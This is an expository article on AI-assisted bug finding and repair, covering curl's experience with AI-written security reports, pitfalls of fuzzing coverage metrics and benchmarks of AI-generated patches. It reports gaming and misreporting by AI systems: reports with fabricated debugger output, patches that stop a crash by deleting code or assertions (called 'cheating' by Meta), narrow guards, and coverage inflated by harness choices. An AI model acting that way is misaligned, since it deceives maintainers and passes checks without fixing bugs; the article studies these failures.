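The curl project, whose data-transfer tool and library run on billions of devices, has the best public record of AI-written bug reports. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on these reports since 2025. The figures show how much a working reproducer helps and how much work remains even with one.

At first many of the reports had no working reproducer. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a talk in which Stenberg described a May 2025 report of a supposed flaw in curl's HTTP/3 code. The report included a proof of concept, setup instructions and debugger output, but the function named in it did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Like the stand-in functions that models wrote for missing code, the report looked right but had no connection to the real program. Because a crash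 transcript is only text, the maintainers needed something they could run themselves.

That month Stenberg wrote that the curl project had not yet received a single valid security report made with AI help (reposted in Willison, 2025). In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that by early July about 20 percent of the year's submissions were AI slop, meaning worthless machine-written reports, and only about 5 percent of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four members of the security team each spent half an hour to three hours on every report. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per genuine vulnerability.

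AI tools could also help produce better reports. Later in 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible problems he had found with a set of AI tools. Stenberg called the findings "truly awesome" in a message that Willison quotes in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*. He said he had already merged 22 fixes and had more than twice as many issues left to examine. Most were small bugs, and he expected one or two security flaws at most.

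Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026, and the submissions changed in March. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem, that nearly every report now involved AI, and that 15 to 16 percent were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

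The end of the payments may have discouraged some careless reporters, but it can't explain a change across so many projects. Stenberg had said in early February that ending them might not make much difference. Better models and better tools around them are the more likely cause.

Laboratories also began scanning open-source code themselves, and they can report far more vulnerabilities than outsiders can check. When Anthropic described the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not disclose their details. The curl project provided an early outside check in May 2026, when Stenberg received a report from someone who had run Mythos on curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that after several hours of work his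 team accepted one of them, at low severity. Three of the others described behavior that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

The next month, the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed curl in cooperation with OpenAI and reported 22 issues of varying severity. The curl project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, wrote about the review. These counts come from one unusually well-tested project, where the easy bugs are gone, so a scan of neglected code might well have a higher confirmation rate.

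A larger batch arrived in November 2026, when an automated email from Anthropic's OSS Scanner reported 45 security vulnerabilities in curl. The project had signed up for the service, which periodically scans open-source projects. In *A gold ceremony to remember*, Stenberg called 45 a lot for a single delivery. He added that if curl had not asked for the scan, other people with capable AI models would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately.

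### Bugs outside the threat model

Whether a bug is a vulnerability depends on the project's threat model, which describes the attackers and inputs the project tries to withstand. The threat model may be a formal document, a few warnings in the manual, or something only the maintainers know. A reproducible crash doesn't reveal the threat model, so it can't show by itself whether the bug is a vulnerability.

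In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for automated bug-finding systems, the systems reported 27 possible bugs in the real projects, in addition to the flaws that the organizers had planted. Engineers reproduced all 27, according to Woeste in *Hack to the Future*, but some did not qualify as security problems. The documentation for Apache POI, a Java library for reading Microsoft Office files, says to expect "any type of Exception when processing documents". An input that makes the library throw an exception therefore causes documented behavior, and programs that use POI are responsible for catching the exception.

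Other findings were real but not useful, for different reasons. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the bugs, which the project had not yet fixed. Some projects had fixed theirs before the engineers finished reproducing them, probably because the teams had submitted their harnesses first, which had then found the same bugs again. One of the competing systems, FuzzingBrain, has since reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and maintainers have confirmed 43 of them. This confirmation rate is much higher than curl's, though projects may define "confirmed" differently.

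Curl's maintainers now face the same kind of dispute almost daily. In posts from autumn 2026, collected under *Category Archives*, Stenberg describes reports with working reproducers in which a model triggers unexpected behavior by combining curl's options in a sequence that no real application is likely to use. In other reports, the failure occurs every time anyone uses the feature in that way. Perfect reproducibility then counts against the report, because a developer would notice the fault long before releasing the application, and it would seldom remain for an attacker to use.

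Experienced maintainers can change their minds about such cases. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* told curl's mailing list that he had confirmed a vulnerability that Friday and then withdrawn the confirmation after deciding it was just a bug. The same evidence can support either verdict, so an automatic score that counts "confirmed vulnerabilities" is subject to the maintainers' uncertainty, and two projects could classify the same crash differently.

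Woeste suggests that bug-finding systems should compare each finding with the project's documentation before reporting it. This would probably have caught the POI exceptions and the three Mythos findings that curl's documentation already covered. It would help less with projects whose assumptions are undocumented. It would also leave the decision to a model reading text, much like the validation agent that changed its verdict on almost a third of crashes.

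For now people make the decision, and they have more decisions to make because reports have improved. By late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. Stenberg wrote that he spent almost all his days on them and might have to cut his hours. He later explained that curl couldn't dismiss every minor finding, because if it refused to register a true vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue, someone else could do so on appeal. On October 26, curl began handling reports of low and medium severity in public, so that anyone can comment on whether an issue is a vulnerability and how serious it is. Attackers can read the discussions too, so the project accepted this risk only for less serious flaws.

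Stenberg still asks every reporter for a reproducer. Without one, he points out, the maintainers have to write it themselves, both to understand the problem and to test the fix. He received a particularly good reproducer in September, when Luna Tong of Anthropic used the OSS Scanner to find a use-after-free bug in curl's HTTP/2 code, where curl used memory it had already released. The report came with a complete environment in which the team could watch the attack succeed, and they confirmed the flaw within hours. They still had to estimate how likely the attack was to succeed outside that environment. That depended on the size of the upload, the victim's system and the arrangement of memory, and a real attempt would most likely just crash the program. The team rated the flaw high rather than critical, and shortened the release cycle by two weeks to get the fix out.

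## When does a gain in coverage mislead?

Most fuzzing runs end without a crash, so engineers usually look at coverage to judge whether the fuzzer tested anything. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 open-source programs, choosing versions with unusually many known bugs. Each fuzzer ran 20 times on each program, for 23 hours each time. In seven of the programs, none of the fuzzers found a bug. Bug counts alone could not distinguish a fuzzer that had spent those hours exploring one of these seven programs from a fuzzer that was broken.

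Coverage can separate the two, because a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs. Coverage also gives quick feedback. In the same study, the fuzzers took only the first 15 minutes of a run to cover most of the branches they would ever reach. A system that writes and revises harnesses automatically needs feedback that fast, whereas a bug may take months to turn up, if there is one.

Low coverage is therefore solid evidence that some code has gone untested, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the tested code is sound. In the `read_name` example, three inputs ran every line without revealing the bug. Without a sanitizer, a bug may go unnoticed even when an input triggers it. A sanitizer adds branches that report errors, so a fuzzer that covered every branch would trigger those reports too. But as Böhme and colleagues point out, covering the branch that reports a bug can be as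 hard as triggering the bug.

A coverage gain is harder to interpret than a coverage total when the gain comes from a new harness. The harness can change which code is measured and how the program's functions are called, so the figures before and after may not measure the same thing.

### Gains larger than the program

Google publishes a table of the largest gains from OSS-Fuzz-Gen. Here are five of its 21 rows, with the percentages as Google lists them:

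| Project | Lines covered before | New lines covered | Total project lines | Total gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| usbguard | 20,979 | 5,463 | 3,564 | 97.62% | 26.04% |
| oneDNN | 77 | 5,434 | 210 | 96.67% | 7,057.14% |
| pugixml | 3,409 | 6,646 | 7,662 | 72.98% | 194.95% |
| casync | 124 | 1,120 | 1,678 | 66.75% | 903.23% |
| mruby | 0 | 34,493 | 71,038 | 48.56% | 0.00% |

oneDNN is a library of routines for neural networks. Human-written harnesses had covered 77 lines of it, and the new harnesses covered 5,434 more. Dividing 5,434 by 77 gives about 70.57, hence the relative gain of 7,057 percent. The arithmetic is right, but the result is so large mainly because the baseline is so small. If the old harnesses had covered 770 lines, the same 5,434 new lines would have been a gain of 706 percent.

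The total gain, which divides the new lines by the size of the project, can also mislead when the table understates that size. For casync, the table lists a gain of 66.75 percent, which is 1,120 new lines divided by 1,678. For oneDNN the same division gives 2,588 percent, because the table puts the whole project at 210 lines. No test can cover more than 100 percent of a program. The 210 lines are only the part of oneDNN that the old harnesses linked, meaning the code that the build combined with them into a program. A harness that calls one small function may link very little of a library, and the new harnesses evidently linked much more. Google warns in a note under the table that extra project code "maybe included when compiling the new fuzz targets" and can result in "high percentage gains".

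The 96.67 percent listed for oneDNN implies a denominator of about 5,620 lines, which appears nowhere in the table. For each of the six projects with the highest total gains, the listed percentage implies a larger denominator than the one listed. The other 15 rows are consistent. The usbguard row also lists the old harnesses as covering 20,979 lines of a project that has only 3,564.

For mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, the baseline coverage is zero. A relative gain over zero is undefined, but the table shows it as 0 percent, so sorting by relative gain puts mruby last despite its 34,493 new lines. The zero is probably a missing record. The *mruby/mruby* page on deps.dev, a package database, lists about 27,000 of mruby's 73,000 lines as covered by fuzzing. If that was roughly the true baseline, and the new harnesses covered all of those lines again, they added only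 about 7,000 lines, or 10 percent of the project instead of 49 percent.

The table is undated, but a copy of the same page from October 2, 2024 has a different one, so the oneDNN figures are more recent. In the older table, Google calculated gains as a share of all the source code compiled for a project, and the largest was 29.84 percent. Two projects appear in both tables. The gain for the XML library pugixml rose from 12.43 to 72.98 percent, and the gain for the library listed as json rose from 10.84 to 41.13 percent. Better harnesses may explain part of these increases, but the change of denominator makes it impossible to tell how much.

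In April 2025, OSS-Fuzz-Gen contributor demoncoder-crypto proposed, in *Fix(experiment): Update coverage calculation logic for #727*, dividing the number of newly covered lines by the number of lines linked with the old harnesses. A maintainer, Dongge Liu, called this inaccurate because a new harness may link different code. He asked for the divisor to be the union, meaning every line that either build links. Suppose an old harness links 200 lines and covers 100 of them. A new harness links those 200 lines and 800 others, and covers 500 lines that the old one missed. The gain is 500 percent relative to the old coverage and 250 percent relative to the old build. Only the union includes every line being counted, and measured against its 1,000 lines, combined coverage rises from 10 to 60 percent, a gain of 50 percentage points.

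Even the union includes code that no input could reach through the harness, such as a feature that the harness never switches on. The amount of reachable code would be a better denominator, but nobody knows it for a large program. Statisticians can sometimes use the frequency of rare items to estimate how many remain unseen, as ecologists do with species. According to *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026), modern fuzzers bias such estimates because they use coverage to decide which inputs to try next.

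### Which code should count?

A harness often needs setup before it can call the target function, such as creating a database, loading settings or building an image object, and it has to release the memory afterwards. This setup and cleanup runs project code. If no earlier harness ran that code, it counts as new coverage, even if the fuzzer's bytes have no influence on it.

Suppose one harness runs 300 lines by starting the whole chat program, but then always sends an empty message, so the function `read_name` exits at its first check every time. Another harness passes the fuzzer's bytes straight to `read_name` and runs all of its lines, of which there are fewer than ten. The first harness covers about 30 times as many lines, but it could run forever without finding the bug.

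Target-function coverage avoids this by counting only the lines or branches inside the function the harness is supposed to test. By that measure, the second harness scores 100 percent and the first scores very little. Harnesses that pass random bytes as a file name would also score low, because they mostly run the branch that handles a missing file. However, the measurement has to refer to the project's own copy of the function, because models sometimes write a stand-in with the same name, which could otherwise score 100 percent.

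The narrower measure works poorly for the many functions that do little themselves and pass the work on to others. A harness can cover a three-line wrapper completely with its first input, while the complicated code it calls, where a bug is more likely, doesn't count. Counting the functions that the target calls would fix this but would also bring back shared code such as memory allocation and error reporting. Someone has to decide which called functions to count, and the best choice will differ from one target to the next.

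Neither measure shows whether the program was in a realistic state when the code ran. The harness that gave LibRaw random bytes in place of an image object covered code inside its target, but in a state that normal use would not produce. Invalid calls can even raise coverage more easily than valid ones, because they can run error-handling code that proper use seldom needs and skip checks that a valid input would have to pass. A harness that goes through those checks may need hours of fuzzing to reach the same lines.

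Some of this extra coverage is legitimate, since testing a public function's error handling is useful, but a coverage report can't show which calls misuse the function.

A coverage total also doesn't show which lines were covered. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 Fuzzing Track* (2025), which describes the scoring of a contest between fuzzers, points out that two fuzzers can cover the same number of edges, or jumps between pieces of code, while having almost none in common. The organizers designed a score that rewards fuzzers for reliably finding edges that others miss. Similarly, two harnesses that each cover 1,000 lines could together cover anywhere from 1,000 to 2,000.

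### Errors in the counting

The count can be wrong even with the right code and the right denominator. *The Things That Count* (Holl, Weiß and Borgolte, 2026) examines how FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, measures coverage. FuzzBench takes its own measurements rather than relying on each fuzzer's figures. It collects the inputs that the fuzzer saved, runs them on a separate copy of the program that contains LLVM's coverage counters, and turns the counts into a report. The paper identifies possible errors at every stage.

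A report on the database engine SQLite wrongly listed about 18.4 quintillion executions of a single branch. LLVM saves time by not counting every branch directly. For an `if` statement, it counts how often the program reached the condition and how often the condition was true, then subtracts the second count from the first to get the number of times it was false. In SQLite, several threads updated the same counters at once, and some updates were lost. In Holl and colleagues' example, the counters showed that the program had reached the condition 1,534 times and that the condition had been true 1,535 times, a difference of −1. LLVM stores counts as 64-bit numbers that can't be negative, so −1 became 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits.

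The absurd total made this case easy to spot, but most reports show only whether a branch ran. They mark a branch as covered if its count is anything other than zero, so a lost update can make a branch that never ran appear covered. A crash can cause the same error by interrupting the program between one counter update and the next.

HarfBuzz, a library that arranges letters and symbols for display, had a different fault. Its test setup deliberately makes some memory requests fail to check how the library handles the failures. A pseudorandom number generator chooses which requests fail, and it isn't reset for each input, so whether an input reaches the error-handling code depends on which inputs ran before it. Holl and colleagues found a branch that counted as covered when they ran the whole corpus in one go, but they couldn't trace it to any single input. FuzzBench makes the problem worse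 by running the saved inputs in order of size, not in the order the fuzzer tried them. When the researchers restarted the program for every input, the same saved inputs produced different coverage totals.

Leftover state also matters for AI-written harnesses, because a validator may accept a harness for any rise in coverage. A few branches that appear or disappear with the order of the inputs barely change a total of 10,000, but they could be enough to pass such a check.

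Other faults make coverage look too low. By default, LLVM saves its coverage counts only when a program exits normally, so a crash erases the coverage recorded before it. FuzzBench has a patch for this, while OSS-Fuzz uses the default. Holl and colleagues removed the patch and measured coverage of Bloaty, a tool that analyzes the size of compiled programs. The fuzzer honggfuzz had produced two crashing inputs across ten runs and lost almost no coverage. LibAFL had produced 409 and lost much more. Without the patch, finding crashes, which is a fuzzer's purpose, can lower its measured coverage.

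The ranking of fuzzers can also depend on how branches are counted. A C++ compiler generates a separate version of a template function for each type of data it is used with. LLVM's summary combines these versions, even though a bug may exist in only some of them. When Holl and colleagues counted the versions separately, HarfBuzz had 32,658 branches instead of 17,228, and the top two fuzzers changed places. LibAFL had led AFL++ by 11,073 branches to 10,920, but with separate counting AFL++ led by 21,044 to 21,042.5 (all medians of ten runs). The new lead is so small that it is really a tie, so the change mainly shows that LibAFL's original lead depended on the counting method.

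The study is a registered report, so the researchers published their plan before running the main experiments. The preliminary results come from four fuzzers and three of FuzzBench's 23 benchmarks. On SQLite, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the lost updates from the program's own random behavior. They plan to measure each fault on all the benchmarks and check whether any published rankings would change. So far, they have shown that small differences in coverage deserve suspicion. They still recommend FuzzBench and LLVM's tools, partly because these measure coverage independently of the fuzzers being compared.

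### Does more coverage mean more bugs?

Böhme and colleagues addressed this question with the experiment on ten fuzzers. Their runs produced 341,595 bug reports, which software and then two engineers reduced to 235 distinct bugs. Coverage and the number of bugs found had an average correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. However, this figure used measurements from throughout the runs, and some correlation would appear between any two totals that can only grow over time.

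The researchers also ranked the fuzzers on each program by coverage and by bugs found. The agreement between the two rankings averaged only 0.50, and the fuzzer with the highest coverage could even be the worst at finding bugs. Agreement was somewhat better in head-to-head comparisons. When two fuzzers differed significantly in both coverage and bugs, the two measures favored different fuzzers on about 11 percent of programs, or 4 percent under a much stricter standard of significance. But people often use coverage because they have too few bugs to compare. When the researchers applied the strict standard only to the difference in coverage, the measures disagreed on 18 percent of programs.

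The agreement figure comes from Spearman's rank correlation. If *n* fuzzers each have a place in two rankings, and *d* is the difference between a fuzzer's two places, then

agreement = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences over all the fuzzers. Suppose five fuzzers come first to fifth by coverage, and the same five, in the same order, come third, first, second, fifth and fourth by bugs. The differences are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 8. The agreement is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

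An agreement of 0.50 could mean that coverage is a poor guide to bug finding, or that the bug counts are unreliable. A program may contain only a few bugs that a fuzzer can find in a day, which is too few for a reliable ranking. Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, later tested the second possibility in *In Bugs We Trust?* (2026) by measuring how well two bug-based rankings agree when they are made from different programs.

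Split-half reliability is a method from psychology that checks whether people who score high on one half of a questionnaire also score high on the other. Madadi and colleagues applied it to fuzzers. They divided a set of benchmarks in half, ranked the fuzzers separately on each half, and calculated the agreement between the two rankings. They then averaged the agreement over up to 10,000 random splits.

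A small example shows why the average matters. Suppose fuzzers A, B and C finish in that order on programs 1 and 2, and in the order C, A, B on programs 3 and 4. The four programs can be split into pairs in three ways. If programs 1 and 2 form one half, the rankings are A, B, C and C, A, B. The places differ by 1, 1 and 2, so the agreement is 1 − 36/24, or −0.5. In the other two splits, each half has one program of each kind, so averaging the places gives A, C, B in both halves and the agreement is 1. The mean over the three splits is 0.5, but a researcher who tried only one split would have seen either 1 or −0.5.

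The team applied the method to two collections of programs. The first was most of the 2022 FuzzBench data, with nine fuzzers and 16 benchmarks. The second was Magma, a benchmark whose designers put 138 previously fixed bugs back into nine programs; the team ran eight fuzzers on 18 of its benchmarks. They also ranked the fuzzers by coverage on one half and compared that ranking with the ranking by bugs on the other half.

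| Rankings compared, each from a different half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs with bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage with bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage predicted which fuzzers would find the most bugs in new programs better than earlier bug counts did. On Magma, the two predicted about equally well. With a single benchmark in each half, the agreement between FuzzBench's bug rankings was only 0.07, so a fuzzer's success on one program barely predicted its success on another.

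Noise in either ranking lowers the agreement between them. Psychologists have a standard correction for this, which divides the observed agreement by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For Magma, that is 0.61 divided by √(0.78 × 0.60), or about 0.89. For FuzzBench, the result is 1.13, which is higher than perfect agreement and possible only because the inputs are estimates. Neither figure is precise, because the correction was designed for test scores, and places in a ranking of eight or nine fuzzers are much cruder. But the figures suggest that noisy bug counts account for much of the disagreement that Böhme and colleagues found.

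Reliability alone would not make coverage a good measure, because a measure can rank fuzzers the same way every time without reflecting how well they find bugs. The figures of 0.63 and 0.61 are better evidence, because they connect coverage to bugs in programs that were not used in the coverage ranking. Still, with figures of that size, a fuzzer could easily rank high on one measure and low on the other. On Magma, the same four fuzzers nearly always took the top four places by coverage, so part of the agreement may come from separating a strong group from a weak one, which is easier than choosing between two good fuzzers.

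The choice of programs matters too. Both collections favor programs with many known bugs, nearly all the fuzzers work in similar ways, and neither collection includes bugs that don't cause a crash or violate a built-in check. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) found that a fuzzer's rank depends substantially on the programs and starting inputs. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023) reports that in a contest run on FuzzBench, three fuzzers excelled at coverage and two others found more bugs than average, while only AFLrustrust did well on both.

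Coverage is likely to miss bugs that depend on a particular sequence of events, such as a chain of function calls. Once a fuzzer has run two functions separately, it gets no new coverage for running one after the other, even if only that order triggers a bug. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, raised this problem in a post about fuzzing with structured inputs, which daily.dev summarizes in *On the effectiveness of mutational grammar fuzzing*. The fuzzer also tends to collect similar inputs, because it keeps whatever raised coverage first. In tests on libxslt, a library for transforming XML documents, fuzzing processes that periodically restarted from nothing found more distinct crashes, and found them faster, than one long run. Restarting loses coverage, at least for a while, so a fuzzer that never gave up any coverage would not restart.

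A small gain can also be worth more than it appears. Böhme and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than half of the bugs appeared in the last two-thirds of the run, while coverage rose only from 90 to 94 percent. In their own data, the number of bugs seemed to grow exponentially with the number of branches covered. Late in a run, the remaining branches are hard to reach, and the inputs that reach them have put the program through many unusual states. A new harness that adds thousands of easy lines in its first minute has not tested the program in this way, even though both gains are measured in the same unit.

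### Coverage as a target for a model

The success of coverage-guided fuzzers may not settle whether a model should try to maximize coverage when it writes a harness. These fuzzers maximize coverage and find thousands of bugs. Böhme and colleagues call coverage "an excellent measurable objective function for a fuzzer", even though they found only moderate agreement between coverage and bug counts.

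But a fuzzer controls only the bytes that go into the harness. Someone else has already written the harness, chosen the functions to call and built the program, so the fuzzer can raise coverage only by finding an input that makes the existing program run more of its code. In both studies, every fuzzer used the same harnesses and the researchers measured all of them on the same build, so no fuzzer could change the denominator.

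When a model writes the harness, it controls most of what those studies held fixed, including which parts of the project the build links, how much setup code runs, and whether the calls are valid. Each of these can raise the coverage figure without making the fuzzer more likely to find a real bug. The oneDNN row shows how far the figure can move, even though there is no sign that the model was trying to exploit the calculation. A ranking of nine fuzzers contains no information about harnesses that differ in these ways, because the comparison didn't include any.

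Keeping the harness with the highest coverage creates a further problem, even if coverage is a good guide on average. Suppose a model writes 100 harnesses for one library. Ninety-five use the library properly and cover between 10 and 20 percent of its code. The other five misuse it and cover 30 percent. A harness picked at random has a 95 percent chance of using the library properly, but a system that picks the one with the highest coverage will always get one that misuses it. As with retries against any imperfect check, writing more harnesses makes this outcome more likely. Training a model with coverage as the reward would apply the same selection repeatedly.

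A direct test would compare harnesses instead of fuzzers, to see whether those with larger coverage gains find more real bugs. OSS-Fuzz-Gen's records provide only weak evidence on this. Google lists 30 bugs that its generated harnesses found, and says that the existing harnesses could not have reached them, so some of the new coverage was clearly valuable. But none of the 18 projects named in the list of bugs is among the 21 projects with the largest coverage gains. This could easily be chance. If bugs and large gains were unrelated among the 272 projects whose coverage had risen by late 2024, the two lists would share only one or two projects on average, and none about a quarter of the time. Also, seven of the bugs are in projects that Google hasn't named.

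Comparing OGHarn and Hopper, the two tools that build harnesses by trial and error, is closer to a direct test of whether coverage can mislead. Hopper had the higher median coverage, so a system choosing on coverage alone would have picked it, but OGHarn found more real bugs and reported no false ones. The tools differ in other ways, so coverage may not explain the difference in bug reports.

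## Does a patch that stops the crash fix the bug?

A quick way to test a patch is to rerun the input that exposed the bug, but a bad patch can easily pass this test.

A bad patch for `read_name` might enlarge the eight-byte buffer to 16 bytes, which leaves the bug in place for names of 17 letters or more. Another might reject every name longer than four letters, including many valid ones, or delete the loop that copies the name. All of these stop the crash, so they count as plausible patches if nobody runs another check.

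Models have written patches like this. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Buttercup, an automated repair system running GPT-5.6 Sol. To fix an overflow in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, Buttercup deleted the whole block of code that extracts details of encrypted connections. People write incomplete fixes too. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites one in the Python library PyYAML that left attackers able to run their own code.

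### Four checks on the same patches

In April 2025, Meta released AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 vulnerabilities that fuzzers had found in C and C++ projects, together with the developers' fixes. Meta also built a simple patch generator and tested it with several models on 113 of the easier cases, where the cause lies within a single function. The generator gave the model the crash report and the source code of the functions listed in it, and asked the model to rewrite one of them. It then compiled the patched program and ran the crashing input on it. If either step failed, the generator sent the model the error message and asked it to try again.

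Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released that same month, produced 73 patches that compiled and stopped the crash. Far fewer survived the later checks:

| Check | Patches that passed |
|---|---|
| Compiles and stops the original crash | 73 |
| Survives ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 |
| Matches the developers' fix in differential testing | 12 |
| Security experts judge it correct | 5 |

The other models had similar results. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, the generator stopped the crash in 61.1 percent of cases, but only 5.3 percent also passed fuzzing and differential testing.

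Fuzzing looks for further crashes, so it can't show whether a patched program still works correctly. To check that, Meta ran the model's version and the developers' version on the same inputs and compared their variables in a debugger. The two patches might change different functions, so the comparison needs a point that both versions reach. Meta's script records the chain of calls that leads to each changed function, finds the last function the chains share, and compares the arguments, local variables and return values in the function that called it.

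Suppose `receive` in the chat program calls `parse_message`, which calls `read_name`. If the model changes `read_name` and the developers change `parse_message`, the last function the two chains share is `parse_message`. The script therefore compares the two versions in `receive`, after the patched code has finished.

The experts reviewed all 44 patches that had survived fuzzing, so their verdicts also measure how well the comparison worked. It passed all five patches they accepted, but also seven of the 39 they rejected. Meta doesn't explain those seven individually, though it lists several gaps in the method. The script ignored values that changed from run to run, along with any field whose name contained "build" or "time". If both versions timed out, it counted them as matching. In some cases the crashing input never reached the code the developers had changed, which left nothing to compare.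 Two versions can also agree on every input the fuzzer generated but differ on others.

Only 42 percent of the patches that passed the comparison were correct, mainly because so few of the patches it checked were correct. It wrongly accepted only 18 percent of the incorrect ones. It accepted all five correct patches, but five cases are too few to estimate how often it would reject a correct patch.

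Meta also reports that the models sometimes prevented the crash by changing or removing code without fixing the cause, which it calls "cheating". They did this more often when the generator prompted them to retry within the same conversation. About 40 percent of Llama's 73 patches needed at least one retry, but Meta doesn't say how many patches involved cheating.

The generator may have encouraged this behavior. It required the model to assume that the cause was in one of the functions in the crash report, which wasn't always true, and didn't let the model decline the task. When the cause was elsewhere, only a superficial patch could end the loop. Meta suggests letting the model answer "I cannot fix it", although this might lower the success rate. The later checks caught most of the cheating.

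### The tests that come with a fix

Developers who fix a bug often add a test that records what the program should now do. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used these tests as held-out checks on AI-written patches. They collected 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects and gave them to three repair systems. They ran each system with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, both released in spring 2025. Each pairing of system and model made five attempts per vulnerability, for a total of 6,270.

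Of these, 2,952 produced a patch that stopped the crash and passed the project's existing tests. The developers' new tests rejected 1,250 of those patches, or 42 percent. The rate ranged from 32 to 50 percent across all combinations of system and model.

One example comes from PHP, a programming language for websites. Its `range()` function returns a list of evenly spaced numbers or letters between two endpoints. PHP assigns a number to each type of value, such as 5 for a floating-point number and 6 for a string of text. To check whether both endpoints were strings, the function added their type numbers and compared the sum with 12. But 5 and 7 also add up to 12, so the function could treat a floating-point number as a string, read the wrong memory and crash. The call `range(9.9, '0')` caused this crash.

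The developers replaced the sum with a direct check of each type, which sends mixed endpoints to the code that handles numbers. A repair system instead added a check just before the dangerous read, so that the function reports an error unless both endpoints are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But according to PHP's documentation, one endpoint can be a number and the other a string, and the developers added a test that checks that `range(9.9, '0')` returns ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9. With the generated patch, that call ends in an error.

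Mistakes like this were the most common. In 54 percent of the patches that failed the new tests, the system had found the right place but broken the program's specified behavior. Another 41 percent changed a different function than the developers did, usually one close to where the program crashed. The rest had coding faults, such as an overflow check that the compiler is allowed to remove.

Yu and colleagues also compared the 1,702 patches that passed the new tests with the developers' fixes:

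- 74 percent were equivalent to the developers' fix.
- 16 percent worked but were slower or harder to understand.
- 10 percent were wrong even though they had passed every test. Some had removed an assertion, a line that stops the program if something that should always be true is false. Others had allocated far more memory than the program needed.

These results imply that only about 52 percent of the patches that passed the ordinary tests were correct. For 28 percent of the vulnerabilities, every patch that passed the ordinary tests failed the new ones, so more attempts would not always have helped.

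### Fixes the model may already know

Another problem with benchmarks of old bugs is that the developers' fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Shen and colleagues looked for signs of this in SEC-bench, a set of 300 known vulnerabilities, where a patch passes if the original input no longer causes a crash. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, passed 97.3 percent of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol.

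Each patch received a score for its similarity to the developers' fix. Matching sequences of code tokens made up 30 percent of the score, and the same comparison with extra weight on keywords such as `if` made up another 30 percent. The structure of the surrounding code and the way data moves between its variables made up 20 percent each. A score above 0.75 out of 1 was treated as a likely sign of memorization. On average, 25 percent of the patches from three coding agents scored that high.

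Similarity is weak evidence of memorization. Many memory errors have an obvious fix, and a programmer who had never seen the chat program might write `if (n > sizeof name) return -1;`. The researchers set the threshold to match human judgments of how similar two patches looked, which can't show where a patch came from. When the same models received only the vulnerable code and had no tools, the share fell to 11 percent. Shen and colleagues suggest that seeing the whole project helps a model recall the fix, but it could also help the model work out the right fix. They acknowledge that they can't trace a patch to training data that isn't public.

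An agent with internet access can look up a fix it doesn't remember. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searched the web for information about a bug in a Go package, opened the official fix and followed the same approach. Its patch passed every test.

To make memorized fixes less useful, Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, which has 213 tasks from 32 projects. They put each old bug into a newer version of its project by reversing the fix, then renamed variables and restructured the nearby code. They also chose only bugs whose cause lay outside the functions in the crash report. For each of the three agents they measured, at most 1.4 percent of patches now resembled the known fix. The drop doesn't prove that the earlier patches were memorized, because the new tasks were also harder.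 About 40 percent of the patches changed none of the code that the known fix changed.

A PatchBench task counts as solved only if the patch stops the original crash and any related crashes found in 20 minutes of fuzzing. On harmless inputs, the patch must also cause no sanitizer errors and produce the same final output as the reference fix. Finally, it must pass every unit test that the reference passes.

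Across 11 agents, 83.1 percent of patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45.3 percent of the tasks. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did best, at 59.2 percent. It also wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed another check. About half of these only added a narrow guard near the crash site. Increasing the budget from $5 to $25 per task raised Codex's solve rate by only about two percentage points, and 67 of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

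A narrow check can turn a crash into a wrong answer that nobody notices. The compiler in mruby, a small version of Ruby, is supposed to pack long argument lists into an array. Because of one wrong number in the compiler, it sometimes didn't, and the part of mruby that runs the compiled program then treated an ordinary value as an array and crashed. The developers corrected the number. An AI agent working on the SEC-bench version of this bug instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. If the arguments aren't packed and the first one happens to be an array, it passes the check, and mruby silently uses its contents as the whole argument list.

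### Have newer models improved?

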